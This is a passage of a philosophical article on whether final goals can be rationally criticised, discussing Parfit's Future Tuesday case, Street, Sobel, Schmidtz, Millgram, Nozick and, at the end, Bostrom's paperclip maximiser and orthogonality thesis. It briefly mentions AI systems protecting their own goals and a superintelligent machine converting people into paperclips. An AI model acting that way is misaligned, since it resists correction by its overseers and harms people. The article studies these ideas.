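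In the same paper, Hubin limits which desires give reasons. An unwilling addict may regard her craving as alien to everything she values, and Hubin finds it more plausible that the craving gives her no reason at all than that it gives her a reason she should override. But he allows that a desire can give a reason without reflecting the person's values. A man walking home in the rain from a formal occasion may have a reason to splash in the puddles just because he feels like it. Hubin therefore proposes that any desire gives a reason unless it conflicts with the person's values. On this view, every desire gives a reason in simpler creatures, which have desires but no values.

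On this proposal, the radio man has a reason to turn on radios if his state is a desire and none of his values conflict with it. Hubin admits that it is hard to say exactly which mental states his theory covers, so he could exclude this one. But he has also said that Humean theories attract people because they link reasons to motivation, as his own does by basing reasons on states that motivate. The radio man's state motivates him, so if it gives him no reason, the power to motivate cannot be what makes other desires give reasons.

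### How much to put into the notion of an end

Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives up the link with motivation. He thinks that whether we should exempt ends from rational criticism depends on how rich our notion of an end is. Suppose a man comes home from shopping with a Rembrandt, and a friend asks whether it was wise to buy it. It would be bizarre for him to answer, "Yes, for I had a tendency to," but not to answer that he had set his heart on it.

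Fehige holds, roughly, that something is a person's end if the thought of it would please her when she pictured it fully. She need not be picturing it now, since a plumber's children matter to him even while he is concentrating on a dripping tap. Fehige adds that the person must be sober, awake and free from undue interference, and that the thought must please her more than the thought of the opposite. A child who tried to get a bicycle but would take no delight in the prospect would be a "zombie" with respect to that desire. Fehige remarks that philosophers who omit feeling from their account of desire are left with the kind of desire found in robots and thermostats.

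Fehige is an instrumentalist about ends in this rich sense, since he thinks that no rational criticism can deprive them of all their force. But he allows that people can be wrong about their ends and can find out by thinking what they are. He discusses the philosopher Henry Richardson's example of a politician who plans to impress voters by helping the homeless. When the politician imagines their condition, he is appalled, and he comes to want to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says that the politician has adopted a new final end, while Fehige says that he has discovered an end he already had.

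Critics may suspect that Fehige has hidden the rational criticism of ends in his definition of an end. He answers that if simply grasping what a desire is for would make it disappear, it is hard to see how it was ever a desire for that thing. This answer seems too quick, because people often want things they only partly understand. Owen Wingrave's cousin, who gave up soldiering after reading his grandfather's letters, may have trained for it for years and loved the idea of it. Fehige would have to say that the cousin never had the end of being a soldier. Yet he was pursuing soldiering for its own sake, and thinking about what it involved made him stop.

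Hubin's objection to another theory raises a related difficulty for Fehige. A woman loves the taste of tripe, but she is squeamish, and for that reason alone would lose her appetite if she vividly pictured where it comes from. Hubin thinks she has a reason to eat it now. On Fehige's test, it is doubtful that she wants to eat tripe at all, though Fehige might say that she wants the taste.

### The dilemma for rational immunity

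The less a goal involves, the harder it is to criticise, but the less plausible it is that the goal gives anyone a reason. If a goal is only a disposition to bring something about, it can't be refuted, because, like a thermostat's setting, it contains no claim that could be false. But if Quinn is right, such a goal gives nobody a reason to pursue it, and the radio man can work that out for himself. If a goal includes seeing something as good, it is easier to understand why the person thinks it gives her a reason, but she may be wrong about what is good.

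The instrumentalist's best hope is to say that a disposition gives a reason only when it involves a feeling of attraction. Smithies and Weiss leave open whether such a feeling represents its object as good or is simply a positive way of representing it. If it is the second, the feeling cannot be false, but it may still be misplaced, as fear of a harmless spider is. The instrumentalist also has to explain why feeling drawn to something gives a reason when merely being driven to it does not. Pleasure cannot explain this, because people can feel strongly drawn to things they would not enjoy. A firefighter, for example, may feel that he must go into a burning building to save a child, knowing that it could kill him. Hubin can avoid the problem by accepting that the radio man has a reason, but a reason of that sort seems to matter very little.

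The same dilemma arises for any disposition installed from outside, whether a surgeon gives it to a woman overnight or engineers train it into an AI system. Hubin thinks the origin makes no difference, because whether a desire is basic depends on how it relates to the agent's present beliefs and desires. On his view, the woman's values may conflict with the new disposition and stop it from giving her a reason, but the disposition would give a system without values a reason if it counted as a desire at all. Smithies and Weiss would ask whether the woman or the system feels any attraction, and Fehige would discount an attraction that existed only because of undue interference. No argument could show that a bare disposition was mistaken, and it might go on producing behaviour indefinitely. But if Quinn is right, it would give neither the woman nor the system any reason to act on it, and either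 could come to see this if able to think about reasons.

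## The man indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays: can a coherent final goal be irrational?

The radio man pursues something he has no feelings about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who feels as strongly about pleasure and pain as anyone does. Parfit argues that what this man cares about is still irrational.

The man is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future except its Tuesdays. During each Tuesday he cares as anyone would about what is happening to him, but he never cares about pains or pleasures he will have on a future Tuesday. He would therefore choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on the Wednesday.

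Parfit rules out every mistake that might explain this choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain. He also knows that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. Parfit allows that people can sensibly choose the worse of two pains, for example as a penance or to toughen themselves, but this man has no such purpose and no other reason for his indifference.

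Suppose that on Sunday he must choose between an operation on Tuesday that will cause agony, with a badness of 100, and one on Wednesday that will cause mild pain, with a badness of 1. He gives no weight to pain on a future Tuesday, so he compares 0 with 1 and chooses the agony. When Tuesday comes, the pain is no longer in the future, so he counts it in full, compares 100 with 1, and would beg the surgeon to wait until Wednesday. But if the surgeon offered him the same choice for the following week, he would choose Tuesday again, even during the agony.

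His attitudes do not conflict at any single moment. On Sunday his beliefs are true, so Hume could find none to correct. His preferences are consistent, he takes effective means to what he wants, and he never breaks Broome's means-end requirement. Parfit still concludes that he is irrational, because the fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational," he writes.

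Parfit's disagreement with Hume is limited. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither attitude can be irrational. He even defends wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example of Nagel's, as "an excellent whim". He objects to people who care less about one of two equally bad pains because of which side of an arbitrary line it falls on. Another of his characters cares equally about the next twelve months and half as much about any time after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. A third gives generously to flood victims less than a mile from his home and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further out.

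Nobody is actually like this, and some readers find the example too crazy to discuss. Parfit (1995) replied in an interview that the man resembles people who care less about pain the further off it is, as most people do. *Reasons and Persons* treats this common bias as more defensible than the man's indifference because it has no sudden cut-off, but Parfit wanted readers to ask whether distance in time is any better a reason to care less about pain than the day of the week. In debates about artificial intelligence, *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the example to question whether great intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

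### The Agony Argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit turned a simpler case against what he called subjectivism. This is the version of the Humean theory of reasons that counts only people's present desires, or those they would have now if they deliberated ideally. Edward (2022), in *St. Petersburg covers, the agony argument, and Notes from Underground*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. With the supporting steps added, it goes like this:

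1. A man knows that some future event will put him in agony.
2. Even after ideal deliberation, he has no present desire that avoiding this agony would serve.
3. If subjectivism is true, only such present desires can give him reasons.
4. So if subjectivism is true, he has no reason to avoid the agony.
5. But he does have a reason to avoid it.
6. So subjectivism is false.

Parfit accepts that nobody can be indifferent to agony while feeling it, since a sensation that a person did not mind would not be agony. As the American philosopher David Sobel explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Parfit thinks that no sensation is bad in itself, but that it is bad to be in the state of having a sensation one intensely dislikes. But a man can know that he will hate something when it comes and not care about it now. Parfit mentions believers in Hell who tried to stop sinning only when they fell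 ill and Hell seemed near.

Agony is a better test of the Humean theory than morality is. Williams said that a cruel husband may have no reason to be nicer to his wife, and many Humeans agree. Far fewer people would say that a man has no reason to avoid being burned next month. Sobel, who defends subjectivism, accepts that the man has a reason and looks for the mistake elsewhere in the argument against subjectivism. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, denies that he must have one.

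### Street's coherent eccentrics

Street holds that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values and the facts. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), she discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", imaginary beings whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly. She argues that the Tuesday man seems irrational mainly because we have not imagined him in enough detail.

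On one reading of the case, the man's preferences really do change at midnight. On Monday he arranges for Tuesday's agony and perhaps hides the surgeon's telephone number, and on Tuesday he searches for it. As Street points out, it is almost as if a different agent took over his body every week. Readers may be horrified because one agent is making another suffer against his will, but that is a moral complaint and does not show that anyone is reasoning badly.

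Alternatively, he might be indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesday as well. Street calls this version Indy, and suggests that some bizarre course of evolution made him detached from his pain every Tuesday, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. He feels the sensation but does not suffer from it in the ordinary way, so he has no cause to dread it on Monday or regret it on Wednesday. Indy is very odd, but once we picture his whole week, it is hard to say what he is doing wrong.

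*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, objects that Indy does not have the attitude Parfit described. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain. His preferences may therefore reflect a difference in how pain feels to him, and anyone might sensibly prefer to have pain on days when it hurts less. Chappell proposes a third version, a man whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about Tuesdays as Tuesdays. If this man mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain is as agonising for him as on any other day.

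Chappell then offers Indy a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences. The first causes intense suffering on a Tuesday, with brainwashing, if necessary, to make him think it is Wednesday. The second causes only moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and had merely been lucky enough to avoid it. If he chooses the intense suffering because it will be on a Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

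This isolates the date better than Street's versions do. It also brings back one of the complications she wanted to remove, because the brainwashed man will beg for the machine to stop, and readers may be responding to his cries. But he agreed to the session knowing this, and agreeing still seems senseless.

Street also gives a more general reply, which does not depend on Indy. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) describes it as an attempt to explain the intuition away. Nearly everyone wants to avoid future agony, or at least wants to be happy later or feels some compassion for their future self, so even on Street's theory nearly everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. People generalise from their own case and conclude that anyone at all must have such a reason. Street thinks they would stop believing this if they managed to imagine a consistent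 being who had none of these concerns.

Street treats an ideally coherent Caligula, a character she borrows from Allan Gibbard, in the same way. He wants above all to make others suffer, and neither further facts nor clearer thinking would change his mind. Street accepts that he has reason to torture people. Part of her defence, as a reader notes in a comment on a post by the philosophy blogger exapologist (2013), is that we should set aside our linguistic intuitions. It sounds wrong to say that Caligula "has a reason" to torture someone, perhaps because people usually say such things when giving advice. Other people can still have excellent reasons to lock him up, since those reasons depend on their values, not his. His victims would probably also like to say that he is making a mistake, but on Street's theory he is not.

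### Whether future desires give reasons now

Sobel thinks subjectivists can agree with Parfit about agony by dropping the assumption that only present desires count. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, on which someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. On Tuesday, Parfit's man will strongly want to be out of agony, which will give him a reason to be out of it. The principle therefore gives him a reason on Sunday to choose the Wednesday operation, even though he doesn't yet care about the agony. Indy will have no such desire on Tuesday, so the principle does not require him to avoid the pain.

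Parfit would say that a subjectivist is not entitled to this principle, because it binds people whether or not they care about their future desires. Sobel answers that every subjectivist relies on some principle of this kind. Subjectivists tell people to take the means to their ends, and to avoid preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, whether or not they want to follow these rules. The principle also doesn't tell anyone what to care about, since it applies only once the person comes to care about something for no further reason. On Sobel's view, a final goal can be criticised, but only because it conflicts with something else the same person wants or will want.

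Nagel once suggested that anyone who gives weight to his own future desires has no good ground for ignoring other people's. Sobel replies that a person lasts through time, so his future concerns are his own in a way that his neighbour's are not. But if a person's future desires give him reasons now, someone who knew that he would become vicious and want to torture people would seem to have a reason now to help his future self do it. Sobel admits that conflicts between present and future values need more discussion.

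Sobel is willing to stop calling his principle subjectivist if it turns out not to be. His view would still derive all reasons from desires that people have no reason to have. In *Responses*, Parfit comes surprisingly close to this view while answering Julia Markovits. He notes that someone can believe both that everyone has reason to care about his own future well-being and that well-being consists partly in getting what one wants. Like Sobel, that person will think that future desires matter now. Parfit calls this view objectivist because it requires people to care about their future well-being whether or not they want to. So the Agony Argument may not count against the idea that nothing matters except what someone, at some time, happens to want.

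Shemmer thinks Sobel's appeal to the lasting person fails. A man's birthday ten years from now will be his birthday, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. Likewise, a future desire will be his, but it doesn't follow that he should take account of it now. Suppose he learns that he will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to make money. He sees nothing wrong with such a life, but it does not attract him at all. It is hard to believe that he must start working towards his future fortune now. Shemmer also points out that people differ enormously in how much weight they give their future concerns, and we don't usually call them irrational for it.

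His own proposal keeps the rule that all reasons come from present desires, but adds that people are often wrong about what they presently care about. For example, twenty-year-old Ilya is planning a road trip with friends. He knows that when they taunt him to drive faster, he will sincerely think an accident matters less to him than it does. So he adopts a policy of treating his future suffering as an important reason. He protects the policy as a country protects its constitution, by giving less weight to any desires that oppose it, even when he is reconsidering the policy itself. The policy is justified because following it usually leads him to act on what he really cares about most.

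This explains why a careless young driver should often think about his future pain even if he feels no concern for it. It does not help with Parfit's man, who is right that he does not care about pain next Tuesday and so has no hidden concern for a policy to protect. Shemmer can accept this, because he does not share the intuition that future agony always gives people a reason to avoid it.

### Can coherence alone condemn the goal?

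The man's attitudes may be less coherent than they look. Michael Smith compares desires with beliefs. Someone with many particular beliefs looks for a general one that would make sense of them, and may give up a belief that fits nothing else. A general desire to avoid pain would make sense of the man's desires to avoid it on every day except Tuesday, but his indifference to pain on Tuesdays is an isolated exception. As Sobel reports, Smith concludes that the man's desires are less coherent and unified than other people's, and that an ideal deliberator would not have them. On this view, reason can criticise a final goal without appealing to facts about what is worth wanting.

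Parfit replies that Smith has to appeal to such facts. A distinction is arbitrary, he says, only if nothing about the things distinguished gives a reason to treat them differently. Smith must therefore claim that falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about a pain if he is to call the man's preference arbitrary. He must also claim that being milder is a reason to mind a pain less, or everyone else's preferences would be arbitrary too. These are claims about what is worth caring about, which a subjectivist denies.

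Sobel thinks this begs the question, because a subjectivist can also explain why one fact matters and another doesn't, by pointing to what the man will want when Tuesday comes. But that explanation appeals to a conflict between his present and later desires. Smith needs to find a fault in the desires the man has on Sunday, and Parfit's objection to that is hard to answer. The man can state his goal as a single rule, to avoid all pain except on future Tuesdays, and he always follows it. The rule seems disjointed only to someone who already thinks pains should be treated alike whatever day they fall on.

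Smith might answer that we judge beliefs in a similar way. Someone who said that emeralds are green except on unexamined Tuesdays would be reasoning badly, even if the claim fitted all the evidence so far. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that good reasoning involves more than consistency. But a requirement that favours some ways of grouping pains over others is not purely a coherence requirement, so Smith would be giving up the idea that coherence alone condemns the man.

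Unity also favours some alarming people. If unity made a set of desires rational, the coherent Caligula's desires might well be more rational than those of a woman who loves her children, collects stamps, plays the cello and cannot stand her brother. He wants one thing and arranges everything else around it, while she has no general desire from which all her concerns follow.

Markovits tries to show that even he is incoherent. She argues in *Moral Reason* (2014) that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing other people. Her argument draws on Kant and can be put roughly as follows:

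1. Caligula treats his ends as worth pursuing.
2. His ends are worth pursuing only because he values them.
3. So he must regard himself, as someone whose valuing can make ends worth pursuing, as having value.
4. Other people's valuing makes their ends worth pursuing in just the same way.
5. It would be arbitrary to regard himself as having value and deny it to them.
6. So he is incoherent unless he values other people too.

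If this argument works, it establishes far more than Smith's. It starts from whatever final goals a person has, so pursuing cruelty would commit Caligula to respecting his victims, and he could discover this by thinking about what he was already doing. Few Humeans would then still call his goal immune to rational criticism.

Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, praises Markovits for making each step clear enough to dispute, and takes up her challenge to say which one is wrong. One step open to dispute is the move from valuing ends to valuing oneself. A man who devotes his life to saving a forest while thinking himself worthless does not obviously contradict himself. Caligula can also answer the claim that other people's valuing works in the same way as his. He can agree that their ends matter to them exactly as his matter to him, but deny that anything matters except to somebody.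 This view treats everyone alike, himself included, and gives him no reason to care about their ends. Markovits would have to persuade him that his ends matter in some sense beyond mattering to him, which he never believed if he is a consistent subjectivist.

The charge of arbitrariness also raises the question that Parfit put to Smith. Caligula gives special weight to himself because he is himself. Most people think this is sometimes a good reason, for example when they spend their wages on their own dinner, but that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is never a good reason to care less about it. Consistency doesn't explain the difference, because both men can apply their rules consistently. Anyone who wants to condemn either man's goal seems to need a claim about what is worth caring about.

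### Are these intuitions evidence about reasons?

Parfit thinks we can see that agony gives people a reason to avoid it, much as we can see that a contradiction cannot be true, so a theory that implies otherwise fails. Street thinks this seems obvious to us mainly because of the kind of creature we are. Animals that did not mind injury tended to leave fewer descendants, so natural selection would have made us dread pain, and think it reasonable to dread it, whether or not there were any independent facts about what is worth dreading.

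An explanation of this sort does not by itself discredit a belief. Evolution also helps explain our true belief that cliffs are dangerous. But that explanation depends on the danger being real, because people who ignored it fell. Street can explain why we think agony is worth avoiding in terms of injuries and descendants, without assuming that it is worth avoiding. Parfit can reply that we do not need a causal explanation of how we know such truths, any more than we need one for arithmetic. The Tuesday example does not settle whether reasons are enough like numbers for this reply to help.

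Parfit sometimes went further and suggested that his opponents did not believe their own theories. The American philosopher Mark Schroeder, in *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, complains that Parfit said this about him merely because he admitted the intuitive force of some counterexamples and then tried to explain it away. Schroeder's complaint is fair. Someone who has measured two lines and found them equal can sincerely say that they are the same length, even if one still looks longer to her. But her measurement gives her a reason to distrust how the lines look, and a subjectivist who explains away the intuition about agony needs a comparable reason to trust the theory more than the intuition.

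That ground is hard to find without relying on other intuitions. Humeans expect us to agree that a man has no reason to drink petrol he takes for gin, and instrumentalists expect us to agree that a man who wants to live is irrational to sit singing in a burning hotel. If our sense that the Tuesday man is irrational reflects only human psychology, these judgements might too. Street has a principled way to treat the Tuesday case differently. She thinks that taking the means is part of valuing an end, so someone who saw no reason at all to leave the hotel would not really value his life. No similar account of valuing rules out caring about every day but Tuesday. But her view makes the singer's mistake hard to describe, because a man who does not value his life is not failing to act on his values.

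## Choosing a career: how reasoning can add or remove final goals

Parfit doesn't say how the Tuesday man became indifferent. Most people can say something about where their final goals came from, and some remember looking for one. The philosopher David Schmidtz describes a teenager, Kate, who wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides on medicine, trains as a surgeon, and comes to care about surgery for its own sake. If she reached this goal by thinking, reasoning seems to have given her a final goal, which Hume said reason could not do by itself.

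Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that ordinary reasoning about means can explain what Kate did. As a teenager, she had the goal of settling on a career, and she could achieve it only by acquiring another goal. Schmidtz calls such goals "maieutic", after Socrates's description of teaching as midwifery, because people achieve them by bringing other goals into being. The goal of having someone to love is another example.

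Schmidtz argues that Kate's reasons for choosing a goal may differ from her later reasons for pursuing it, so she can choose medicine in order to have a career without pursuing it as a means to having one. He loves to write, and he may have nurtured that love partly because it would help him get a university job, but he could still want to write after he retires. Hubin gives a similar example of a woman who has so often turned on a tap to get a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for no further reason. Her thirst explains how she got this desire, but the desire no longer depends on it.

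If Kate had wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But her goal of settling on a career disappears as soon as she achieves it, and her new goal of being a surgeon takes its place.

Her more general goal of finding things to live for may last all her life, and perhaps surgery is only a means to it. Schmidtz answers this objection with a case in which Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only to have someone to live for, she could simply look for someone else, as she did when she was single. She can't, because she had come to love him in particular. She also had a reason to let herself become so attached, since loving him this way gave her more to live for.

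### A good choice of goal and a goal worth having

Schmidtz thinks his account goes beyond instrumentalism because it lets people choose and criticise their final goals. But each choice it recommends is a means to something the person already wants. He aims to show how final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se", and someone who believes in rational immunity can agree with that. Suppose a rich aunt offers to pay Kate's university fees if she comes to love golf. Kate has an excellent reason to take up golf and hope that she grows to love it, but the money doesn't show that golf is worth loving. Her wish for a career likewise gives her a reason to start caring about something like surgery for its own sake, whether or not it is worth caring about in that way.

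Schmidtz suggests that Kate choose among careers by asking how much each would give her to live for. This depends largely on whether the work would make her feel that she was doing something important. The most important work won't necessarily give her the most to live for. Someone may think that ending world hunger matters more than coaching children's football, yet have more to live for as a coach because the larger task would leave her overwhelmed and frustrated. A good career for Kate would also suit her talents and be difficult enough to absorb her.

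Even so, if no career stands out, the best Kate can do is pick one and hope to grow into it. She may be tempted to keep putting this off. *Rational Powers in Action III*, a blog post by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, discusses a baker who would always rather listen to the radio for one more moment than get on with his cake. No single moment makes a difference, but if he always does what he prefers, he will never bake the cake. Tenenbaum concludes that instrumental rationality must permit people to pass up what they most prefer at a given moment, and must sometimes require them to. Similarly, Kate can put off her decision for another day without harm, but if she does so every day, she will never choose a career.

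Schmidtz's tests would not rule out a terrible goal. Persecuting a minority might absorb someone completely, suit her talents and make her comrades depend on her. The tests count against this goal only if it leaves her with less to live for than she could have had. Schmidtz makes this criticism of a chess grandmaster who thinks chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else.

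Kate could not have reasoned her way to a career in surgery without an earlier goal that a new one would serve. Schmidtz tries to show that no goal has to remain unsupported by reasons. People begin with an instinct to survive, but their will to live weakens unless they find something to live for, so they have a reason to acquire final goals. Those goals then give them a reason to survive, so each goal supports another in a circle. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which is meant to be left behind. But this circle would support almost any goal that sustained a person's will to live. Schmidtz concedes that his argument does not apply to someone who has no desire to live, unless another desire, such as a wish to escape boredom, can take its place. An agent with one absorbing goal would have no reason of this kind to look for further goals if acquiring them would not help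 it achieve the one it had.

### Reasons to be rid of a goal

The same sort of reasoning can count against a final goal. In one version of Kate's story, she plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but all her friends find her playing intolerable. She wants to be good at what she does, and she realises the guitar will never give her that satisfaction. Schmidtz also describes Bob, who thinks being high on drugs is good in itself. A drug habit would make Bob less able to pursue his other goals and less inclined to care about them. Other people could no longer depend on him, and being depended on is one of the main things that make people feel their lives matter. Bob therefore has reason to reject the goal even if there is nothing wrong with being high.

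Hubin separates criticism that depends on the effects of having a desire from criticism that does not. The case against Bob's goal depends on its effects, and would fail if someone invented a drug that left him as capable and reliable as before. Criticism of this kind can still give a person reason to stop wanting something, as with Amelia's hopeless relationship with her mother. If Kate's longing to play distracts her in the operating theatre, she might sell the guitar and fill her evenings with other things. If the longing then fades, she will have lost a final goal because of her reasoning.

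Unless Kate has other goals that matter more to her than playing the guitar, she has no reason to give that goal up. The goal itself usually gives her a reason to keep it, because she will play less if she stops caring. (Predictions that AI systems would protect their goals rest on the same reasoning.) There is an exception when wanting something makes it harder to get. Schmidtz describes a student who says that all she wants is to be happy. He thinks she will become happy only by caring about other things for their own sake, so even her single goal gives her a reason to acquire others.

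### Making a vague goal specific

Kate wants a worthwhile career but does not yet know what to look for, and much of her thinking may go into deciding what such a career would be. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai called an essay on this kind of thinking "Deliberation Is of Ends", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found a similar view in Aristotle. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle treats finding and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem, which people can get wrong. Kolnai was less confident that this is reasoning at all, and Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, quotes him as calling it "shot through with arbitrariness". Henry Richardson's doctoral thesis, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, tries to make it less arbitrary by requiring people to choose the specification that best fits all their other ends. Schmidtz objects that deciding how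 to pursue an end does not assess it, since someone can decide to run two miles without asking whether to exercise. This seems right about exercise, although a person who finds every specific version of a goal unappealing may well give up the goal. This kind of thinking is useful only if Kate's end is vague, and she could not apply Richardson's test if she had no other ends.

### Learning from experience what to want

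The Aristotle scholar Sarah Broadie argued that people cannot infer a specific end from a vague one unless they have a premise about what the vague end consists in, and she doubted that they could get one. Millgram thinks they can get it from experience. He imagines wondering whether seeing a mime troupe would be an entertaining evening. He cannot tell from his friend's description of the show, but he can find out by going. Kate could similarly spend a month on a surgical ward.

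Suppose Kate wants to operate and also to know her patients for years, but finds that the surgeons on the ward seldom see anyone twice. In his doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Millgram argued that learning what the things we want are really like can show that they are incompatible, and that reason then requires us to revise our desires. An instrumentalist can accept that Kate should reconsider, because she has discovered a fact that brings her own desires into conflict. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, many theories that base rationality on desires count only the desires a person would keep if she were well informed and thinking calmly. In their view, such a theory abandons the Humean approach only if it also excludes desires as objectionable in themselves.

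Millgram's proposal about pleasure is a greater threat to instrumentalism. His example is Michelle, who looked after office plants and found a tree that had lost almost all its leaves. She tried to save it because replacing it would be expensive. When it recovered, she was thrilled and came to want to care for trees and bring living things back to health.

An instrumentalist will probably say that Michelle had always wanted pleasure and had found a new way to get it. Millgram thinks this gets the role of pleasure wrong. When he sees milk in the refrigerator, he is convinced, without inference, that it is there. He thinks pleasure is a similar judgement that what one is experiencing is desirable. It can be mistaken, as a drug addict's often is. Displeasure works the same way. Pat, a dancer in New York, supported herself by waitressing and lost one job after another. She noticed that she was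 crying all the time and took this as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing. She says she gave up waitressing for that reason, not to stop feeling miserable.

Millgram thinks that hedonists make the same mistake as someone who notices that inquiry usually produces firmer convictions and concludes that its aim is conviction rather than truth. A man who sought out persuasive salesmen just to acquire more beliefs, true or not, would soon stop being persuaded. Millgram expects that someone who seeks out pleasures he takes to be no sign of anything desirable will likewise soon stop enjoying them. This seems too strong, since plenty of people go on enjoying novels they consider worthless. Millgram could answer that these readers must see something desirable in reading them, but then it is hard to imagine what would count against his theory.

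If Millgram is right, final goals are not immune to rational criticism. If Kate felt dread throughout a month on the ward, that would be evidence that surgery is not worth wanting for its own sake in her case, much as an empty shelf is evidence that there is no milk. But a Humean can reply that if surgery is desirable for Kate, it is desirable because she enjoys it, and that her enjoyment is not evidence of some further fact. Millgram accepts that different things are desirable for different people, so the fact that people enjoy different careers is unlikely to settle the dispute by itself.

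Andrei Buckareff presses a related objection in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, his review of Millgram's 1997 book. A man who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. Buckareff points out that the man may only be predicting that he will enjoy the next pint and using this prediction to satisfy an existing desire for beer. Millgram replies that people often face situations so new to them that none of their existing desires matches what they learn. Buckareff is not certain that this answers the objection. An instrumentalist could say that a general desire for happiness matches everything. But Kate cannot pursue happiness until she has worked out what it would consist in for her, and Millgram sees no good reason to deny that working this out is practical reasoning.

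Millgram's book also argues that if desires needed no support from anything else, people could rationally want whatever they chose to want. Kate could then stop agonising and start wanting to be a surgeon. Most philosophers think nobody can do this. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, replies that instrumentalists can allow it. On his view, acquiring a desire is an action open to a rational agent, and her existing motives determine whether she has reason to do it. Those motives therefore also limit how often it would make sense. Kate could then acquire a final goal for a reason without years of growing into it, but, as with Schmidtz, the reason would come from what she already wanted.

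Learning from pleasure requires a capacity for enjoyment. A student who never enjoyed or disliked anything could learn every fact about a surgeon's day and still lack this kind of evidence. She might take someone else's word for it, as Millgram might believe a friend who said the mime show was vastly entertaining, but the friend would need to have seen the show and have tastes like his. Even people with normal feelings have no set procedure to follow. Millgram's *Coverage Shortfalls at the Library of Agency* (2023) contrasts life with chess, where nobody proposes halfway through a game that weakening the enemy king's armies should be enough. In life people do reconsider their objectives this way, and he admits that it is typically hard to tell whether they have reached the right answer.

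### Nozick's constraints on preferences

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a long list of constraints on preferences that could be added to instrumental rationality. Some are coherence requirements. For example, Kate should not prefer surgery to research, research to general practice, and general practice to surgery. She also should not want prestige while wanting not to want it. An instrumentalist can accept both requirements.

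Nozick also thought that a rational person prefers, other things being equal, to have what she needs to make choices, such as being alive. He considered it irrational to prefer being dead for no reason. Instrumentalists can explain why this preference would be irrational for Kate, who can't operate on anyone if she is dead. They can't explain why it would be irrational for someone who wants only to be dead, so in her case Nozick's constraint goes beyond instrumentalism. But Nozick would then have to explain why she should care about being able to choose when she wants nothing else.

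Another of Nozick's constraints is, roughly, that someone who prefers one thing to another should have a reason for the preference, be willing to reverse it for a small gain, or have a reason not to reverse it. This appears to require reasons for final goals. Suppose that Kate loves surgery, can say nothing in its favour, and would refuse a small payment to stop loving it. She could say that she refuses because she would operate less if she no longer loved it. If this counts as a reason, almost any strongly held goal will pass the test, including the Tuesday man's. If it doesn't, Nozick is asking for more than an instrumentalist can supply, and has to say what sort of reason would count.

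He applied a similar idea to the origins of people's preferences. A belief may be rational partly because it came from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and a rational preference may also need the right kind of origin. Kate's love of surgery grew over years of training, but a hypnotist could have given it to her in an afternoon. If a good process only has to produce preferences that fit together, a careful hypnotist could meet the standard, and the constraint adds little to coherence. If a good process must lead people to want what is worth wanting, the constraint goes well beyond instrumentalism, but it depends on claims about value that instrumentalists reject. If Kate hates being manipulated, that would give her a reason to distrust a love of surgery that came from hypnosis, but a student who did not care where her goals came from would have no such reason.

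## The paperclip maximiser: from Hume to the claim that intelligence does not fix goals

Kate could find reasons to give up surgery or the jazz guitar because she cared about other things. Writers on artificial intelligence often imagine an agent with only one final goal. Their standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a machine that is far more intelligent than any human and has the sole final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would turn whatever it could reach, including people, into paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford.

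Many people feel that such an intelligent machine would realise that paperclips are not worth all this. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe a similar assumption, usually unspoken, that AI systems will become more moral as they become more capable. Bostrom (2012) opposed this view in *The Superintelligent Will* with what he called the orthogonality thesis. He pictured how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants as two axes at right angles, so that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

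Bostrom qualified the thesis. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. He allowed that a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is logically possible, so people who knew how to make a machine superintelligent might still find it very hard to give it the goal they wanted.

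### What Hume contributes

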